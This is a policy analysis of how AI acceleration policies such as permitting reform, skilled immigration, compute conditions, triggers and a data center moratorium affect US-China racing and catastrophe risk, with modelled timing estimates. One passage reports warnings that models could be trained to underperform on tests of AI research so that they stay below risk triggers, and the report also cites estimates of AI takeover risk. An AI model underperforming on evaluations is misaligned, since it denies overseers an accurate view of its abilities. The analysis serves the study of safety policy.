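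These percentages assume that danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because its AI can defend against the rival's. If the rival's development stays dangerous until it reaches that milestone too, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. With the same pause, the chance would be 47% if the rival adopted half of the leader's progress in safety. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results.

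Some ways of slowing the leader can also increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the leader has no rival. With a rival racing, the same cap raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, and the rival draws close while both countries have very dangerous systems. Limiting capabilities research to 5% of compute throughout, and giving 25% to safety, lowers the global chance to 41%.

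This is a problem for anyone who plans to race first and stop at the last moment. Even with a rival, the leader in the 18-month scenario does best to pause at the start. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the best time to start the pause is month 14.8, but the chance of catastrophe is still 49%.

### Copying and theft

A faster leader also gives its rival better models to copy through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its models. Companies that distill a model can skip much of the expensive training that produced its abilities.

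The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers can keep the gains from each new generation of American models they distill. It notes that MiniMax, one of the three companies, already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. To make distillation harder, the IFP wants companies to be able to share evidence of it without breaking antitrust law, and wants the government to help them develop common safeguards. These measures would widen the American lead without giving American companies more compute.

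Theft could erase the lead much faster. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. The IFP says AI companies can't currently stop a well-equipped state from stealing them. If a policy speeds up the leader and the rival then steals its best model, both countries have the dangerous system sooner than they otherwise would, and the leader no longer has a lead it can use for safety work.

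The IFP therefore recommends security guidelines for withstanding attacks by states, and a government facility to test them. It cites an estimate by the research organization RAND that a secure data center for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at a larger scale. Until leading companies have such protection, an assessor should not assume that a policy that speeds up the leader by a month also adds a month to its lead.

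### Whether a stronger position helps an agreement

A wider lead might also affect whether the two countries agree to slow down together. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes four ways the United States might approach advanced AI:

- Plan A: The United States and China agree to slow down, and each checks that the other complies.
- Plan B: Without a strong agreement, the US government helps build a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it on safety research. It may also sabotage rivals that refuse to cooperate.
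- Plan C: Companies race with little government involvement. The leaders worry somewhat about safety and gather compute now so that they can slow down later.
- Plan D: Companies race, the leading one is not worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the risks.

Under Plan B, a country gains a lead and then uses it for safety work. Under Plan C, companies do this themselves. Marsh thinks Plan A is much safer than Plan B, and Plan B safer than Plans C and D, but considers C or D most likely. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) adds a Plan E, in which almost no one makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

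Marsh objects that building a lead changes what each country could expect without an agreement. If the United States gets better at racing, China's prospects in a race get worse, so China has more reason to negotiate but the United States has less. Marsh thinks a stronger American position may help if the United States wants a deal and China is delaying. If both want one about equally, it could leave fewer terms that both would accept. If China is pushing for a deal and the United States is reluctant, it could make agreement much less likely.

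In Gan's model of an agreement, both countries stop capabilities research and pay for monitoring. If the rival secretly resumes, the leader initially has 12 months to find out and respond before the rival catches up. That time shrinks during the pause because the rival's compute keeps growing, so monitoring has to become more intensive. With Gan's illustrative values, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If the rival had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the same agreement could not start. By this measure, an American compute advantage makes a deal easier to keep.

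An advantage in the race itself has the opposite effect in the model. If the leader expects 60% of the control over AI in a renewed race instead of 50%, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months, because the rival gains less from complying and has more reason to cheat. Gan assumes that an agreement gives each country the share of control it would have had in the race. If China could negotiate better terms than that, a weaker position in the race would give it more reason to sign, as Marsh suggests.

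Marsh is unsure whether export controls on chips are good or bad. The controls would deny China compute if powerful AI comes soon. But they encourage smuggling, which makes it harder to count chips under a later agreement, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Marsh is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking equipment, especially if the United States allows more exports of chips whose location can be verified.

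Anthropic disputes that export controls are speeding up Chinese chipmaking. It points out that Beijing's largest chipmaking programs began years before the controls, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Those figures support the view that the controls still work, but they don't show how much Chinese firms would have invested without the controls.

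Marsh also doubts whether very secure data centers would reduce risk overall. They would slow the rival by making theft much harder, but they could also hide a sudden advance from other governments. They may also speed up the leader, because companies have more reason to push the frontier when they don't expect anyone to steal their models. Marsh prefers to begin with a register of AI chips and a tested method of converting data centers so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Both would make an agreement easier to verify without improving either country's position in a race.

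### What models of racing find

Even a wide American lead over China may not give any single company time to spare for safety. The leading American companies are so close to one another that one that paused for a year could lose to a domestic competitor.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety work makes AGI less dangerous but delays it. In this model, dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts effort toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them builds AGI. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect that achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

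In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Cheaper power or faster permits would therefore accelerate AGI, but an assessor would also need to look at competition between companies to tell whether they raised the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing companies would get through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule for all three set the share of compute each could use for capabilities research at the level that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

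Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for being first. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without the prize, a company would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, even though it counts a third of the danger it creates. Gan chose the racing speed, then calculated how strongly companies would have to compete to produce it, so the model can't show whether real companies behave this way.

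When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its competitors slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Voluntary promises about safety don't solve this problem. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race. To use a national lead to gain time for safety, the United States would probably need a rule that binds all its leading companies.

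### Evidence that leaders spend a lead on safety

The American lead has at times been well over eight months, but American companies did not stop capabilities research. This is only weak evidence about what they would do in future, because earlier models gave them less reason to stop.

Fear of falling behind is one obstacle. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A wider lead could ease that fear, but American companies would still have a commercial incentive to beat each other.

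Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to using a lead for safety. In April 2026 the company released the model only to selected partners, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The IFP expects Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model with comparable abilities widely by the end of 2026, which would give defenders about eight months. But Anthropic delayed only the general release of a finished model and kept working on the next one. The partners used the time to repair software, which would help little if a later model escaped human control.

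Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is closer to what the argument requires, but its modeled effect is two to three days, about 1% of an eight-month lead.

The IFP says that with a longer lead, American companies "could" move compute from automated AI research to safety research and commercial uses. None of its seven recommendations for extending the lead would require them to. The new power plants and data centers would be available for capabilities research as soon as they opened, but whoever led the companies and the government several years later would decide whether to pause.

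## Weighing the other benefits and redesigning the policy

The permit reform would bring frontier AI forward by about eight days, but it might also lower electricity bills and make existing models cheaper to use. An assessor can sort the benefits by whether they come from more capable systems arriving earlier, wider use of existing systems, or something unrelated to AI. Only the first kind requires acceleration. A redesigned policy might deliver the others without speeding up frontier AI, so they justify the acceleration only if no such redesign would work.

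### Counting each benefit once

Some benefits are hard to classify as coming from frontier research or from diffusion. The IFP lists cures for diseases among the possible gains from more advanced AI, but also suggests that companies could move compute from automated AI research to applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If today's methods could find a cure with more compute, the cure is a benefit of diffusion and does not depend on the next frontier model.

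The easiest benefit to count twice is the use of the new chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. If the reform gives such a company five more units of compute and it divides them in the same proportions, 2.25 of them serve customers. A sponsor who values all five as if they served customers, and then adds the value of earlier breakthroughs, counts the chips used for capabilities research twice.

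Benefits should also be measured against the counterfactual. In the permit example, an assessor who estimates the acceleration from the 5% of compute that the reform adds should also use that 5%, rather than the announced 20%, to estimate new jobs or tax revenue. And if a cure would have come anyway, the reform's benefit is that the cure arrives eight days sooner.

Deaths from ordinary causes can also be counted twice. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may include these deaths in the state risk of waiting, as Bostrom's model does. Their estimate of what a month is worth then already includes the lives that earlier AI would save, so counting them again as a separate benefit would exaggerate the case for speed.

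### Comparing lives saved with lives at risk

Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts deaths in 2026 at 174,349 a day. As an illustration, suppose powerful AI would prevent 10% of them. Getting it eight days sooner would then save:

174,349 × 0.10 × 8 = about 140,000 lives

INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives a world population of 8.3 billion. In the invented example used earlier, eight days of acceleration raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, the expected cost among people now alive is:

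8.3 billion × 0.001 = 8.3 million deaths

The expected deaths outnumber the lives saved by about 60 to one. The number of lives saved would be the same if the benefit arrived gradually. If AI took ten years to reach the point of preventing 10% of deaths, and every step came eight days sooner, the total would still be 140,000 lives.

Raising the share of deaths that AI prevents cannot reverse the result by itself, since even preventing every death for eight days would offset only about a sixth of the expected loss of life.

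A lower estimate of the added risk can reverse this conclusion. The benefits and the added risk balance when eight days of acceleration raise the chance of extinction by about 0.0017 percentage points. With the other numbers in the invented example unchanged, this happens if a month of safety research removes about 0.9% of the danger ahead instead of 3%. Doubt about the whole account can also reverse the conclusion. On these figures, someone who gives the account less than a 1.7% chance of being right, and expects no effect on extinction if it is wrong, should favor the earlier date. If acceleration lowers the risk, as it does in the example with a state risk of 0.01 a month, the lower risk and the other benefits both favor speed.

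Counting years of life instead of deaths can also mislead, if the longer lives AI might bring are counted only for the people saved. Bostrom supposes that people would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch. The people killed in the catastrophe would otherwise have had the same AI eight days later, so they lose those longer lives too. Counting only the 40 years people have left now for each person killed therefore understates the loss. If AI prevented all deaths, this mistake would give a gain of nearly 2 billion years against a loss of about 330 million.

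The same goes for living standards. An extra 0.1-percentage-point risk of death shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about 15 days. Earlier AI would give that person eight days of better living. Eight days of improvement can't outweigh the loss of 15 days of the improved life, however good life becomes.

All these figures leave out future generations. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that very long delays could be best for all possible future people if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. In a discussion of his 2026 paper, he said he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only people now alive, but he thought it might be one part of a more plausible view.

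### Skilled immigration

Easier immigration for scientists and engineers has large benefits outside AI, but it can also bring in people who advance frontier AI capabilities. US law allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and normally limits people from any one country to 7% of them, so applicants from India and China often wait for years.

A large share of the leading AI researchers in the United States are immigrants. In its 2025 recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan, the IFP said that most PhD-level AI researchers in the country were foreign-born and that immigrants had founded 66% of the top AI startups. The University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60% of AI-related PhDs from American institutions in the last decade. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz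 and Tan, 2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China.

Some measures cover only elite researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) revisited a data set of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 (15%) were of Chinese origin and worked at US institutions.

None of these shares measures how much research a visa adds. That depends on what the person would have done without it.

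| Without the visa, the researcher would have | Effect on frontier AI | Effect on the US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the United States on a temporary visa | Little, unless a green card lets the person move to a frontier company | Little |
| Worked for the same company in another country | Small, from closer work with colleagues | Little |
| Worked for a Chinese developer | Speeds up the frontier if the person joins a leading US company | Widens it by helping the leader and slowing the rival |
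| Worked outside frontier AI | Speeds up the frontier by the person's full contribution | Widens it by helping the leader |

Researchers who move between countries can speed up frontier AI research even though the number of researchers in the world stays the same. The IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, so a researcher who moves from China to the United States may be able to run many more experiments.

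Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program admits 10,000 scientists and engineers, of whom 100 join capabilities teams that employ 5,000 people in total. The teams grow by 2%. At the labor elasticity of 0.4 used earlier, this brings the last milestone forward by just under three days. If half of the 100 would have done the same work anyway, the acceleration is about 1.3 days.

In the invented risk example, 1.3 days of acceleration would cause about 1.3 million expected deaths. The other 9,900 immigrants would each have to save more than 130 lives to offset that. Someone who accepts those risk figures should care more about where the 100 researchers work than about any other feature of the program. For someone who thinks AI is a normal technology, the 1.3 days hardly matter, and the program's value depends on the other 9,900 people.

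Foreign scientists could contribute a lot. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, in which 13% said their labs had lost researchers. ITIF attributes foreign scientists' departures to changes in both research funding and immigration policy, so easier visas alone might not bring them back.

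Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone. Relaxing visa rules could add many researchers if those rules caused most of the drop, but would add few if better jobs in the specialists' home countries caused it.

The effect also depends on which career stage a policy targets. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 AI graduates of top US doctoral programs and also conducted surveys and interviews. They found that immigrants commonly reach leading AI companies through internships, and that advisers' industry ties matter more for immigrants' internships than for native students'. Admitting more doctoral students may therefore take five years or more to affect frontier research, and by then AI systems may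 do much of the work. Giving a green card to a researcher already in the country could affect it within months.

Some safety advocates support easier immigration. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) has recommended "streamlined immigration pathways for top AI talent" to the US government. Its parent organization is known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS AF lists the measure under competitiveness, next to making more AI chips in the United States. It is arguing for an American lead, and it doesn't estimate how much the measure would accelerate capabilities research.

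### Narrower eligibility

A visa program could keep most of its benefits by leaving out capabilities research at frontier companies. In the example above, this would exclude 1% of the immigrants and prevent nearly all of the acceleration. Many proposals instead favor AI workers. The IFP recommended adding AI fields to the list of shortage occupations, reserving unused green cards for AI talent, and starting a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Visas limited to AI would bring few benefits in other fields and more acceleration per person.

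An exclusion is hard to maintain because people change jobs. An engineer who arrives to work on medical software can later join a frontier company unless the visa ties them to one field, and that restriction would make the visa less attractive and give employers more power. The government could also require a license for work on frontier models under export rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country. But those rules stop applying when the person becomes a permanent resident.

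Indirect effects weaken the exclusion further. If immigrants take jobs in cloud computing or chip design, American colleagues may move to frontier research. An excluded researcher may also join a rival developer abroad, in which case the policy would slow the leader and speed up its competitor.

### Conditions on how companies use compute

A government could require companies to use new compute for customers or safety research. If the condition covers only the new chips, companies can satisfy it by using those chips as required and moving their older chips to capabilities research. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use.

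If the company with 100 units of compute, 50 of them in capabilities research, receives five more units to be used only for serving customers, it can move existing customers onto the new chips and use some of the old ones for research. It can still raise research compute to 52.5 units, as it would have without the condition, and frontier AI still arrives about eight days sooner.

A company-wide limit closes this gap. If capabilities research can use at most 47.6% of all the company's compute, it gets 50 of the 105 units, the same as before. The five extra units go to customers or safety research, and the direct acceleration disappears. Extra revenue could still pay for more chips later, but the limit would apply to them as well.

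The limit needs a definition of research, and companies have ways around most definitions. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models, count that work as serving a customer, and then buy back the best results. It could also stockpile data before the limit starts. Separating training from inference (running a finished model) would not be enough for an inspector, because companies use inference to make training data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and give auditors extensive access to the companies. Even then, people could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply, and those methods would be ready when the limit ended.

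### Paired funding for safety and defense

A policy could allow some acceleration and pay for enough safety research to offset it. If safety research removes a constant share of the danger each month, a rough estimate of the increase needed is:

increase in safety productivity = time lost ÷ time available

Safety research would have to be about 1.5% more productive throughout an 18-month period (about 548 days) to make up for losing 8 of those days. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for it. A company that now gives safety 5% of its compute could achieve the 1.5% increase by raising that share to 5.3%.

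The formula covers only the knowledge that safety research produces, so this small amount of extra research wouldn't replace eight lost days of negotiating a treaty or training inspectors. The research also has to be work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If a government grant pays for work that a company had already planned, the company can spend the money it saves on capabilities research.

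A pledge can also shrink relative to a company's total compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. If a company's compute doubles every six months, its original stock is a sixteenth of the total after two years. A requirement based on the company's compute at any given time avoids this.

Giving safety research more compute leaves less for other uses. Gan finds that taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research delays them. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% with compute taken from customers lowers the chance to 58%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Doing more of the safety research early lowers the chance to 51% for the same loss,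 because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. Paired funding should therefore start before the acceleration. However, a permit can last for decades, while Congress usually sets research budgets one year at a time.

Whether to take safety compute from capabilities research as well depends on how much compute that research already uses. In Gan's comparison, taking it from research is the better option when research uses more than about 64% of the total, even if customers could use all the available compute once development ends. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

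Safety research can speed up capabilities. Gan tested fixed rules against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. Under the ten assumptions where safety research did not advance capabilities, not knowing in advance which assumption was right raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. Where safety research did advance capabilities, not knowing raised it by as much as 5.9 points under the main budget when customers could use all the freed compute. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the results of mandatory safety research, so that any advance in capabilities also helps their competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of these experiments, which would make the results less relevant to frontier models.

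Larger budgets might still be worthwhile. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites Jones's estimate that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk would be justified. Jones also raised the possibility of paying for safety research with a tax on AI chips. Such a tax would slow capabilities research somewhat, unlike a grant from general revenue.

Funding vaccines and secure software would protect people from misuse of AI, even if frontier capabilities arrived no sooner. It would do less against a system that escapes human control. Defenses also take time to build, so funding that arrives with a new capability may come too late.

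### Triggers and expiry dates

A trigger lets a policy operate freely until AI reaches a specified capability or level of risk, then adds restrictions. The IFP thinks this could help people with different forecasts agree. People who doubt that AI will soon automate research expect it to stay below the threshold, so they give up little by accepting the trigger.

The restriction has to start early to prevent much acceleration. In the 18-month scenario, removing the extra 5% of research compute after month 12 cuts the acceleration from about 8 days to 4.6, while removing it after month 6 cuts it to about 2. If AI crosses the threshold in month 6 and officials debate the evidence for another six months, the acceleration rises from about 2 days to 4.6.

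The AI Futures Project warns that companies may also try to avoid the threshold by training models to perform badly on tests of AI research, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on such tasks. It also worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached the milestone, companies may already have passed more dangerous ones.

If the restriction is a pause on capabilities research, its value depends on what companies do with the freed compute. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 if safety research continues at its usual level, and by 0.255 if the research compute moves to safety. If companies move all compute to customers, safety learning slows to half its usual rate, and a pause that begins after month 14.8 increases the danger overall. The IFP's plan allows companies to move resources toward either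 diffusion or safety, so the same trigger could have very different effects.

An expiry date ends a policy automatically unless legislators renew it. It works best for tax credits or annual visa quotas, which stop having new effects when they lapse. Data centers built under the policy, researchers who have become permanent residents, and published methods would all remain after it expired. Companies may also hurry to use the policy before it ends, which would bring some of the acceleration forward. Putting an expiry date on a safety condition is riskier, because the new compute would remain after the limit on its use ended.

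## A full assessment: building data centers and power supply faster

The permit reform in the earlier examples was hypothetical. Its closest real counterparts are two IFP recommendations, one on electricity and one on data centers. A bill in Congress would instead stop construction. The bill would probably change when advanced AI arrives far more than the recommendations would, because a government can halt construction in a day but needs years to speed it up.

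### The two proposals

The IFP starts from a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that data centers could use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. A single training run might then need 4 to 14 gigawatts (GW). For comparison, Epoch AI puts New York State's peak demand at about 31 GW.

To supply this power, the IFP wants Congress to speed up grid connections, partly by giving faster service to power plants and data centers that agree to cut back when the grid is congested. Congress would also simplify environmental permitting and stop presidents from disrupting projects that already have permits. Power line developers could go to a federal regulator after states had had a year to act. Federal credit would support new power lines and factories that make scarce equipment such as transformers. Data center developers could join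 a fund that pays for grid upgrades and insures other customers in case a promised data center never opens.

The second recommendation would create special industrial zones in communities that opt in, with the approval of state and local governments. Projects in a zone would receive faster federal permits. In return, developers would sign enforceable agreements to provide benefits such as direct payments, school funding or apprenticeships. They would also have to build, bring or buy enough new power generation for their sites.

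Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the opposite proposal in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts each. The bill would ban new construction and halt projects already under way. It would also ban upgrades, and because it defines data centers to include server racks, companies might not be able to replace old chips with better ones.

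The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The government would have to review AI products for safety before their release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and new data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Affected communities would have the right to refuse new data centers. American companies could not export hardware for AI data centers to other countries until those countries had comparable laws.

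In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Sanders's office called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". But companies could still train new models in their existing data centers. And the required safety review applies to products before release, so Congress could end the moratorium without any check on systems that companies use only internally to automate their research.

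When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats made large gains in November, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

### What is holding up construction

In late 2026, developers were waiting for several things besides permits.

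Equipment shortages are one obstacle to building data centers faster. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, mainly because power hardware is scarce. Buyers of transformers used to wait 24 to 30 months and now wait four or five years. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also reports a shortage of skilled workers. AI chips are in short supply too, so a finished building may stand partly empty.

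Local opposition is growing. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which is due to last a year. By August, 127 other US jurisdictions had similar measures, according to Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026). Texas halted new grid connections for data centers during an audit of every project in the queue. The final report is due in mid-December, according to Capstone's *This Year's Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*.

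The November elections added to the pressure. Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Afterward, energy analysts at Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a very different figure. It found that by October local bans were holding up only 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW expected to open in 2027. Orennia counted plans that might run into trouble, while Tom's Hardware counted projects that bans had already delayed.

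Companies would never have built most of the 191 GW. In December 2025, Egan quoted a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies, in which market analysts expected data center growth to need not much more than 65 GW through 2030. Many grid connection requests are duplicates, as McKinsey's *Powering AI* points out, and some developers only want to sell their place in the queue.

Money may now be the tightest limit. US stocks lost about $3 trillion in November. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) point out in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that AI stocks had begun to fall weeks before the Democratic election victories that Trump blamed for the losses. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers,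 fell 17% the following week. In *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) still expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027, but consider everything from 2028 onward uncertain.

### How much sooner the recommendations would bring advanced AI

Suppose, as before, that AI fully automates coding in January 2028 and that expert-level AI follows in July 2029. Compute doubles every six months, and the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5. Suppose also that Congress adopts both recommendations in 2027.

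The largest projects would come too late. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so even lines finished in half that time would open after July 2029. Flexible grid connections and opt-in zones could have an effect sooner, perhaps from January 2029.

Local bans hold up 2.3 GW of capacity. As a middle estimate, if zones freed the same share of capacity every year, new capacity would rise by about 6%. At this rate of growth, equipment less than a year old makes up three quarters of all compute, so total compute would rise by about 4.5%.

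Companies would have built some of this anyway. Suppose they would have built 30% of it elsewhere in the United States and 20% abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models how construction costs, taxes and delays affect where companies build, but gives no figure for this policy. The 20% seems plausible because the United States had almost three quarters of the world's AI compute in May 2025. A frontier company can use a data center in another country for the same research, so the projects built abroad also don't count towards the increase. Subtracting both shares leaves an increase of about 2.3%, which brings expert-level AI forward by just under two days.

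| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Chips, equipment or money | Local bans | Permits and grid connections |
| Increase in new capacity | 0% | 6% | 25% |
| Increase in total compute | 0% | 4.5% | 19% |
| Share companies would have built anyway | Not applicable | 50% | 0% |
| Effect begins | Not applicable | January 2029 | July 2028 |
| Expert-level AI arrives sooner by | 0 days | Just under 2 days | 22 days |

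The high case assumes that companies complete only half of their planned capacity because of permits and grid connections, rather than transformers, and that the reforms recover a quarter of the lost half. It also assumes that the reforms take effect within about a year and that chips and money are plentiful. All of this is unlikely in late 2026.

These estimates assume that frontier companies receive their usual share of new capacity and keep dividing compute between research and customers as before. Research compute then rises by the same percentage whether research takes half of the total or two thirds. If research starts with half of a company's compute and gets all of the extra compute, the middle estimate doubles to 3.4 days. Data centers that serve only other businesses would not speed up frontier AI.

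If expert-level AI is many years away, there would be time to finish the new power lines. Even then, a lasting 19% advantage in compute could save no more than about a month and a half, because that is how long a company needs to add 19% more compute.

### How much later the moratorium would bring it

If the moratorium takes effect in January 2028 and compute stops growing, the research that would have taken 18 months takes nearly 32 months. Other assumptions give much shorter or longer delays.

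| What happens under the moratorium | Delay to expert-level AI |
|---|---|
| Compute stays constant until expert-level AI arrives | 13.7 months |
| Same, but companies raise research from 50% to 75% of compute | 7.8 months |
| Same, but companies cut research from 50% to 30% | 22.9 months |
| Compute keeps growing abroad and doubles every 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Congress ends the moratorium after a year, and growth resumes from the old level | 7.1 months |
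| Congress ends it after a year, and companies catch up at once | 1.8 months |

Even the shortest of these delays is about 30 times the middle estimate for the recommendations.

The last two rows depend on what happens to chips during the ban. Chipmakers could keep producing them for companies to stockpile, which would create an overhang that disappears as soon as the ban ends. But few companies would want to buy chips that lose value in a warehouse, so chipmakers might cut production instead. The export ban is meant to prevent the growth abroad shown in the fourth row. How well it would work depends partly on whether the United States could apply it to chips made in Taiwan and sold elsewhere.

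MacCarthy and Klaus think scarce compute would shift companies from training to serving customers, because training would become more expensive, a rival's investment would be less likely to win customers away, and most revenue comes from serving customers. But they were writing about a partial slowdown. Under a full freeze, a company could expand its research compute only by taking compute from customers, and it might do so to get ahead if it thought it was close to automating research. According to the IFP, leading companies already favor development over customers.

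### Bills, local costs, clean power and China

Researchers at four universities project that data centers will raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030, and by as much as 57% in some states, as Korolov reports. Sources disagree about how much data centers have raised bills so far. The Columbus Free Press describes a study that found some of the largest price increases in states where demand was shrinking, partly because customers had installed solar panels. Bank of America disagreed and blamed higher gas prices and growing demand, including from data centers.

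The IFP's zones would spare other customers higher bills if developers actually paid for their own generation and grid upgrades. Bills would fall only if the reforms added more supply than data centers used. A moratorium would remove the new demand, but it could also leave utilities with plants and lines that no longer have a customer, and households might have to pay for them. The IFP's plan includes an insurance pool for this situation.

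More capacity would also make existing AI cheaper and easier to use, and a moratorium would make it scarcer. Host communities gain jobs and property tax revenue, though tax breaks can cancel part of these gains. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that residents worry about water, noise and land as well as electricity.

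These reforms could help or hurt clean power. Faster permits would help solar and wind farms, and protection for projects that already have permits might help them most. *American Energy Under Threat*, from the solar trade group SEIA, says federal decisions put more than half of planned electricity capacity at risk in 18 states. But the same reforms would also help gas plants. Axios reported in August that developers had not yet started building about 86% of the gas capacity planned or under construction in the United States, so much of it could still depend on data center demand.

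The recommendations would widen the eight-month US lead over China by at most about three weeks, and probably only a few days. The IFP notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and added over 430 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, so power is unlikely to hold China back. A moratorium with no end date could use up the entire US lead. Its export ban would slow Chinese companies too, but it would not stop them from renting chips already abroad.

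### What the public thinks

According to the IFP, a supermajority of Americans told Gallup they oppose an AI data center in their area. Korolov cites an Embold Research survey in which local opposition was 71%, up from 42% a year earlier. In Ohio, 71% favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Rike and Buchanan cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote.

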